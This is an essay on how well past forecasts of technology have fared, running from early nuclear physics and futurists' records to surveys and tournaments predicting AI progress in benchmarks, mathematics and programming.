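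Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. Physicists were breaking up atoms by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. His forecast was wrong because a different process worked, one that calculations about protons could not have revealed. It relied on neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before Rutherford's remark. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. In late 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split uranium. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split more uranium in a chain reaction.

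Many physicists still thought an atomic bomb was out of reach, because 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out what would happen in pure uranium-235, which makes up nearly all the rest. According to the Linda Hall Library, they estimated that the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction, was just one pound. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told a British government committee that a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy life across the centre of a big city.

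They also warned, in a passage that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, that wind would carry radioactive material, which might kill people several miles away. They argued that the best reply to an enemy's bomb would be to threaten to use another. Air Force Magazine's *Seeing a Super-Bomb* (2013) calls the memorandum remarkably prescient for this early statement of nuclear deterrence.

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the critical mass but that their analysis was fundamentally sound. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, roughly a hundred times their figure. Their low estimate made the bomb look much easier to build than it was, but it didn't change the answer to the main question of whether an aeroplane could carry one, since 50 kilograms is still light enough. Nobody had yet seen a nuclear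 explosion, so this is a clear case of theory making up for a lack of similar experience.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some of the project's scientists considered whether the explosion could burn the whole atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and make more nuclei fuse. Nobody could safely settle this by experiment. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a report of August 1946, and their argument probably resembles the reasoning before the test.

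They compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. The gain per second for each nitrogen nucleus is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,N\,\langle \sigma v \rangle\, Q,$$

where $N$ is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre and $Q$ is the energy from one fusion. The cross-section $\sigma$ is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, $v$ is their relative speed, and the brackets mean an average over all collisions. The half is there because two nuclei share each reaction. Air loses energy mainly because its hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes. The burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss.

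Nobody had measured $\sigma$ for two nitrogen nuclei, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that every collision in which the nuclei touched caused a fusion and released the most energy that seemed possible. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just above 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

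They also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. They calculated that this would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material, whereas only about one kilogram fissioned in the Nagasaki bomb. Such a large volume of air would also lose energy faster through collisions between electrons and light.

The report still allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and recommended more work. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had raised a broader objection that spring, before an underwater test that he feared might ignite the sea. He thought that even the best mind lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen far beyond existing experience. His objection is very close to the argument from poor transfer, and physicists can indeed only calculate the effects of reactions they have thought of.

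But Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and the people who did had good reasons to think they weren't missing anything important. They understood the electrical repulsion between nuclei very well and could list the nuclear reactions possible in air. Weapon designers later found it hard to start a large fusion reaction even on purpose. In 1979 two physicists calculated that the sea would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains before a bomb could ignite it. Even then the bomb would have to be 20 million megatons, while the largest ever exploded was about 50 megatons.

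### The Castle Bravo test

Theory was less accurate in predicting the size of an explosion. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel. Scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020), the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

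*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) concludes that the usual explanation is false. That explanation is that the designers failed to account for the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. It appears in popular histories and in internal documents at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and if true, it would be an example of a theory failing because it left something out.

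The designers did know little about lithium-7. Between March and July 1954, estimates of how readily it produces tritium, a fuel for fusion, rose more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated the test with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with different programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be fully understood. For decades, then, even specialists drew a false lesson from this failure. The designers' ignorance of lithium-7 would have made their prediction too low, so it was easy to assume that it explained the whole error.

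Nobody can say exactly why theory failed at Bikini, but the question there also left less room for error than the earlier ones. Frisch and Peierls could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still be right that a bomb was possible. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only an upper limit, so they could exaggerate every uncertain quantity in the same direction. The Bravo team needed the actual yield, and an error of little more than a factor of two meant far more fallout than they had planned for.

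### Following a trend

Forecasters who don't understand a process in that much detail can still measure how fast something is changing and assume the trend will continue. This has worked well for computers. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes Richard Albright's 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967 about technology in the year 2000. About 80% of the computer and communications forecasts were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright's explanation was that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, and continued to do so.

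Other trends stopped. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and thought that one of them, Alvin Toffler, often picked trends that were about to end. Toffler pointed out that the top speed of human travel had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. He expected such acceleration to transform society, but airliners today are no faster than those of the 1960s.

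Forecasters can also misread the trend itself. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and would gain more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths, so it is a poor guide to how long the oldest people can live. Kurzweil, who had built his forecasts on exponential growth, expected too much growth, whereas most people in the experiments on exponential growth expected too little.

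Someone can predict a trend accurately and still be wrong about how people will use a technology. Patrick Dixon, another futurist, was roughly right about how much the cost of telephone lines would fall, and concluded that homes would have many lines. People bought mobile phones instead, though Dixon had expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did.

### Electricity and the use of analogy

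Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about two more decades for them to supply half. Productivity in manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to show how long even a very important technology can take to raise productivity.

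At first, many factories replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that required new buildings and working methods, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. An engineer in 1900 who correctly judged what motors could do might therefore still have badly misjudged when they would make workers more productive.

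David was interested in electricity because of computers, on which American companies had spent heavily by 1990 with little visible effect on productivity. He argued that computers, like electricity, might raise productivity only after years of reorganisation. US productivity growth did speed up from about 1995, consistent with the analogy, but it slowed again about ten years later.

David's comparison rests on structural similarity. A dynamo and a computer look nothing alike, but companies have to reorganise to get the most from either. Buckminster Fuller, the architect who popularised the geodesic dome, relied on surface similarity in a prediction Luu collected. He thought people could one day be sent by radio, because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies.

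These two analogies are easy to tell apart now, but in 1990 it would have been harder to rule out a comparison between computers and some technology that never repaid its cost. One success also doesn't show how often such comparisons work. A forecaster using an analogy also has less to check than one using the other methods. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate each uncertain number and see whether their answer changed, and someone following a trend can at least see when new figures depart from it. Someone using an analogy may not learn it was the wrong one until the outcome is known.

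### What reviews of many forecasts have found

The nuclear forecasts are famous partly because they were very wrong or very right, so they can't show how often forecasts succeed. Collecting many forecasts and scoring them all is a better method, but few researchers have done this for forecasts more than 20 years ahead. Kott and Perconti, two US Army scientists, compared their own results with Albright's and with two other reviews. In 2011, Parente and Anderson-Parente revisited predictions about mental health care made in 1981, and in 2013, Fye and colleagues studied technology forecasts that gave specific dates.

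| Review | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Technology in 2000, predicted in 1967 | Judged to have come true | About 80% for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 possible developments in mental health care by 2011, predicted in 1981 | Happened, or didn't happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a predicted year | Happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
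| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 | The technology existed, with partial credit | 76% |

The gap between 14% and 76% comes partly from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would appear in 2020, 24 years later, it would have to appear within about seven years of 2020. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would be wrong under this rule, but Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020.

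The 81 statements came from sources including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior Army scientists then rated the statements in their own fields. A technology counted as existing if someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale, or used it even experimentally.

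The forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright's results were similar, although the two sets of forecasts were about thirty years apart. Forecasts about weapons that hit targets in direct view did worst, at 50%. Several of these concerned lasers and electromagnetic guns.

Kott and Perconti made the forecasts easier to score by leaving out the vaguest ones. They also removed conditions such as "if research succeeds", so a cautious forecast could be scored as wrong. More importantly, they didn't count new technologies that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who correctly names five new weapons scores 100%, even if a sixth that nobody named decides the next war. Kott and Perconti consider failing to predict a technology just as serious as predicting one that doesn't appear.

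### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (June 2022) defended long-range prediction. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics doubted that anyone could see that far ahead. He asked Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers, which made their fame unlikely to depend on having been right.

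Most of the predictions were about developments at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, 44% of Asimov's predictions were right, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He wrongly expected vehicles to float a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein got only one of his 17 hardest predictions right. Karnofsky called the three writers' combined record mediocre but far from hopeless, and thought that today's more careful forecasts of AI should do better.

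Luu reached a much harsher conclusion later that year. He started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that those with enough clear predictions to score were right 10% of the time or less. Dixon got 10%, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu objected that Karnofsky had left out near misses instead of counting them as misses, and that Arb had given credit for statements too vague to be wrong, such as that computers "may well" help people to be more creative.

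Accepting the first objection and counting every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong lowers the three writers' combined score only modestly, from 44% to 37%. The rest of the gap between the two reviews must come from which people they chose, how bold those people's predictions were, and how strictly the scorers read them. Luu's objection to vague statements is stronger, because a prediction that couldn't have failed shouldn't count as a success.

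The two also disagreed about Kurzweil. Karnofsky called his record somewhere between mediocre and fine, partly because of a project in which volunteers graded 105 of his predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Yet in that project, false or weakly false grades outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only three came out as "true". But the same method gave only 32 clearly false ones. Most fell in between, so a single score depends heavily on how the scorer counts them.

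Luu also looked for people who had predicted well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right, and memos by Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s described the importance of the internet very accurately. These people knew their subjects in detail, while most of the futurists seemed to know little more than the buzzwords. This suggests that expertise can partly make up for a lack of precedent. But Luu picked these people from memory because their predictions had turned out well, and well-informed people can also predict badly. Steve Ballmer, a later head of Microsoft, had equally good information and said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

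### How memory and vague wording distort the record

Luu points out that a forecaster who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has 20 successes to advertise. Few people will look up the other 480. The same selection happens across forecasters. If 1,000 people each answer five yes-or-no questions by coin toss, about 31 will get all five right. Prediction looks easy if people remember only those 31, and hopeless if they remember only the most embarrassing failures, such as Rutherford's remark.

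Vague wording lets people decide afterwards what a prediction meant. Some of Fuller's admirers credit him with predicting Bitcoin, because he said the world would have an energy-based accounting system for wealth, and computers use energy to create bitcoins. Luu listened to the original interview and found that Fuller had described something very different from Bitcoin. Admirers of Kurzweil put his accuracy at 86%, but Luu got 7% when he checked the list of predictions that one of them had cited.

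Even a fair score means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his reported bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. This takes good judgement, but as Luu notes, Caplan's method would never predict a great change until it was already very likely. A forecaster who makes bold predictions and gets half of them right could be much more useful to someone preparing for a new technology.

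### Whether capabilities were easier to predict than effects

Arb's scorers separated predictions about what a technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture, which allows a rough comparison of the two. The table leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses.

| | Correct on capabilities | Correct on economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
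| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on capabilities. If the ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong, the totals fall to 42% and 31%, so the difference doesn't depend on leaving them out. Nobody matched the two kinds of prediction for difficulty, though, which could explain part of the difference. *Futurism’s Track Record*, a short post based on impressions from reading many old predictions, similarly concludes that futurists have judged fairly well what would be technically possible, though they were often too optimistic about dates, and have shown little ability to foresee long-term social consequences.

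Kott and Perconti scored the military forecasts only on whether technologies were ready. They left out predictions about how wars would be fought, and avoided scoring a weapon's impact because that depends on whether a war happens. Their figure of 76% is therefore evidence only about predictions of capabilities.

Effects are probably harder to predict because they depend on people's choices as well as on the technology. Several of the futurists in Luu's review expected computers to make the supply of goods extremely efficient, with parts arriving just when factories needed them. None of them mentioned that companies holding so little stock would be vulnerable to disruption. From 2020 the pandemic caused shortages in many industries, even though supply chains were much less tightly timed than the futurists had predicted.

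People have sometimes foreseen social effects when the incentives were strong and simple. In 1901 H. G. Wells predicted that faster transport would let city dwellers spread out into suburbs, and Frisch and Peierls saw that a country facing an atomic bomb would want one of its own. Frisch and Peierls were less successful at predicting how countries would use the bomb. They thought Britain might consider it unsuitable because it would probably kill many civilians, but in 1945 Britain agreed to its use against Japan.

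## Forecasts of AI compared with what happened

Futurists rarely say how likely they think their predictions are, so reviewers argue over what counts as a success. Many forecasts of AI since 2022 are easier to check, because researchers have asked large groups of people precisely worded questions that call for probabilities, dates or figures.

A single probability is hard to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecaster may have misjudged it, or this may be the one time in ten. Over many questions, though, about a tenth of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. Forecasts from large groups are generally well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts broadly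 matched how often events happened, although they were biased in some areas with serious consequences.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament about threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The 169 participants, superforecasters and experts in these subjects, made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025 researchers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, and the institute scored the forecasts for those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

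Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual result, with figures from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
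| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate. Both groups expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 4.50 dollars and the experts' was 3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

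The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Participants therefore did not consistently underestimate new technology. The AI experts may have seen something that the superforecasters missed, or experts may tend to be optimistic about their own field, which happened to help in AI. The results don't show which explanation is right. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

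However, the average participant did no better than two very simple rules: predicting that nothing will change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Still, neither expertise nor a record of accurate forecasting improved much on extending the current trend.

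Pooling forecasts helped more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. A median works well when people make different mistakes, because forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low. It helps much less when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

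The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on humanity's survival deserve most trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The best short-term forecasters were about as worried about AI as the worst, so short-term accuracy doesn't help settle who is right about the long term.

### Why related surprises count for less

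Four AI results that superforecasters thought unlikely all happened. If the four were independent, like separate rolls of a die, and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the chance of this would be

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 1 in 32,000. That would be overwhelming evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

But the four tests all measure how well AI answers difficult questions, and a better way of training language models would probably raise the scores on all of them. If the results were so closely linked that the least expected one never occurred without the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of that one, which is 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. A good forecaster who answers many questions will sometimes be that unlucky.

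The truth is somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians often describe a set of related results by the number of independent results that would carry the same information. If $n$ results are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, this effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Four results with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to $4/3.4$, or about 1.2, independent results. Nobody has measured the correlation for the tournament's AI questions, but if it is close to 0.8, the four misses amount to little more than one large miss. They show that people in 2022 underestimated how fast language models would improve, but they are much weaker evidence about how people judge unfamiliar technologies in general.

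More worryingly, correlation means that someone who misjudges the general pace of AI will be wrong about mathematics, programming and biology in the same direction, so the errors won't average out.

### Whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem

Forecasts about mathematics are a more detailed case, because the forecasters explained their reasoning and their forecasts soon went out of date. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one.

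*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of AI forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. That August and September, 277 of them estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar estimates.

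Forecasts varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more. Those with high forecasts often pointed to AI's recent gold-level results at the Mathematical Olympiad. Those with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and seems to need new concepts. They also noted that only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved in 25 years.

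Experts also disagreed about how close AI was to solving any of the Millennium Prize Problems. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. In June the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems.

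The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he said he began with the question's exact wording. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had accepted the solution, which its rules allow only two years after publication. A solution accepted by the end of 2027 would have to be published by the end of 2025, so he almost ruled out that date.

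For the later dates, Mayland considered that the problems had stood for roughly a century on average, by his estimate, and that one had been solved. He gave more weight to Hassabis's statement, after asking himself whether it was serious or hype. He also worried that he might be overestimating how hard the problems would be for AI because they seemed extremely hard to him, which is human projection, although he did not use the term. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed, asked why, and decided that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

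On 8 September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as specialists in the subject.

If the two-year rule applies, Clay cannot accept this solution before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% for 2027 will probably score very well. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If the answer for 2027 is no, Mayland will score $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, and someone who said 10% will score 0.01. But anyone who took the 2% as a forecast of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

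The 2030 question is a better test of judgement about AI. If Clay accepts a solution by then, Mayland's 40% will score $(0.4-1)^2 = 0.36$, compared with 0.64 for the experts' 20%. Clay may not accept a correct solution in time, since it took more than seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems solved before. Some of the experts may also have had the rule in mind, which would make their low figures weaker evidence of their views on AI than they seem.

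Hassabis came closest on the date. A rival company produced the solution in about 20 months, slightly longer than he had said. It was reasonable to discount his forecast because people with a financial interest in AI often exaggerate, but he also knew more than most of the panel about how the work was going.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Another of the seven problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It implies that a simple estimate of the number of primes up to any number $n$ has an error not much larger than $\sqrt{n}$. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

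Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just days earlier, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters on the institute's panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

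The Metaculus figure exaggerates the mistake, because many people who enter a forecast there don't return to update it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the estimate was in the 2040s as recently as July, and thinks that by November forecasters really expected a date before 2035, though still well after 2026. Some standing forecasts also come from very few people. Only 17 had contributed to Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), where the median forecast was December 2035 for an AI to settle a Millennium problem by itself and have the result published in a journal.

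A central estimate of 2035 doesn't rule out 2026 either. If the chance of a proof is the same every year and there is an even chance of one within nine years, then the chance in the first year is

$$1 - 0.5^{1/9} \approx 7.4\%.$$

The chance of a proof in the first 40 days is about 0.8%. In a forecast quoted by Mowshowitz, Claude put the chance within a 40-day window at only 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. In Mowshowitz's view, its main mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

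That suggests a partial defence of the human forecasters. Alpöge's timeline dates the result to 16 November, four days before the announcement, so some of the standing forecasts were about something that had already happened in private. Outsiders could not have known this, but they knew that AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took that result seriously. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether a proof by AI was still several years away. He replied that people shouldn't be sure of such things any more, because the weaker version already had most of the consequences of the full one. This was good advice, but he could hardly have been wrong because he named no date. One reader of his blog made a better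 forecast, betting a penny that the problem would be settled by the end of 2027. As with Luu's futurists, though, people who lost similar bets have less reason to mention them.

One response to the surprise is that the problem may have been easier than mathematicians thought, in which case they misjudged the problem more than they misjudged AI. A rival draft proof of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, gives this some support, but the draft has problems and mathematicians are still checking it. Häggström calls this kind of response mostly a way of avoiding an uncomfortable conclusion. He quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who replied that finding much more efficient methods for AI might also turn out to be "easier than expected". The distinction makes little practical difference to a forecaster, because the predicted date was wrong in either case.

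Forecasters can also overcorrect. After the announcement, people betting on prediction markets turned to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within about a week, the market odds of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low, but that the jump was an overreaction.

### Forecasts that were closer

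Forecasts of AI's programming ability have also tended to be too low. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the percentages make it seem.

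By spring 2026 the panel's forecasts were more ambitious. The median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% chance of completing programming tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

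A different group did much better on such tests. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, later reviewed their answers. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

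| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real programming faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
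| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in billions of dollars | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. These results contradict the idea that people always underestimate AI. Still, OpenAI's new o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, so some forecasters had less far to extrapolate than it appears from the table. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the five tests tend to rise together, so five good forecasts, like related surprises, count as fewer than five independent ones.

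People who expected human-level AI very soon forecast higher scores on FrontierMath than the rest, but they were no more accurate across the survey as a whole. Relying on existing trends seems to have been the most successful method. Forecasts for Cybench were far off partly because some people expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the trend.

Trend extrapolation also worked for predicting AI's skill at forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, writes that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems are now probably about as accurate as superforecasters, though not clearly better.

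Some people have also predicted specific achievements well. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author had listed solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad among the more modest advances to expect from AI that year. Several systems got perfect scores in July. The same author had also forecast that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, and judged the result ambiguous. AI agents were solving open problems by then, but some people doubted that they could explain the work well enough to write the paper.

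### Forecasts that expected too much

A trial in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that programmers overestimated how much AI would help them. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts expected a larger reduction. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

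As in the experiments with simple writing and arithmetic tasks, the programmers never saw how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. The trial was small, though, and tested the tools of early 2025. Its participants also knew their projects so well that AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer.

METR then ran a larger study and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. So people's expectations were wrong in early 2025 but may have become roughly right within about a year, mainly because the tools improved.

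Some predictions about whole jobs have stayed wrong for longer. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at detecting particular conditions on scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also advise other doctors, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for the diagnosis. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

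Driverless cars were also much slower to spread than many people in the industry had predicted. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. At the end of 2024 they provided only about 0.27% of such rides in the United States. Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which is what doubling every year from that starting point gives:

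$$0.27\% \times 2^3 \approx 2.2\%, \qquad 0.27\% \times 2^6 \approx 17.3\%.$$

The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland suspected they had given too little weight to regulations and the need to expand city by city. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because capabilities build up faster than people put them to use.

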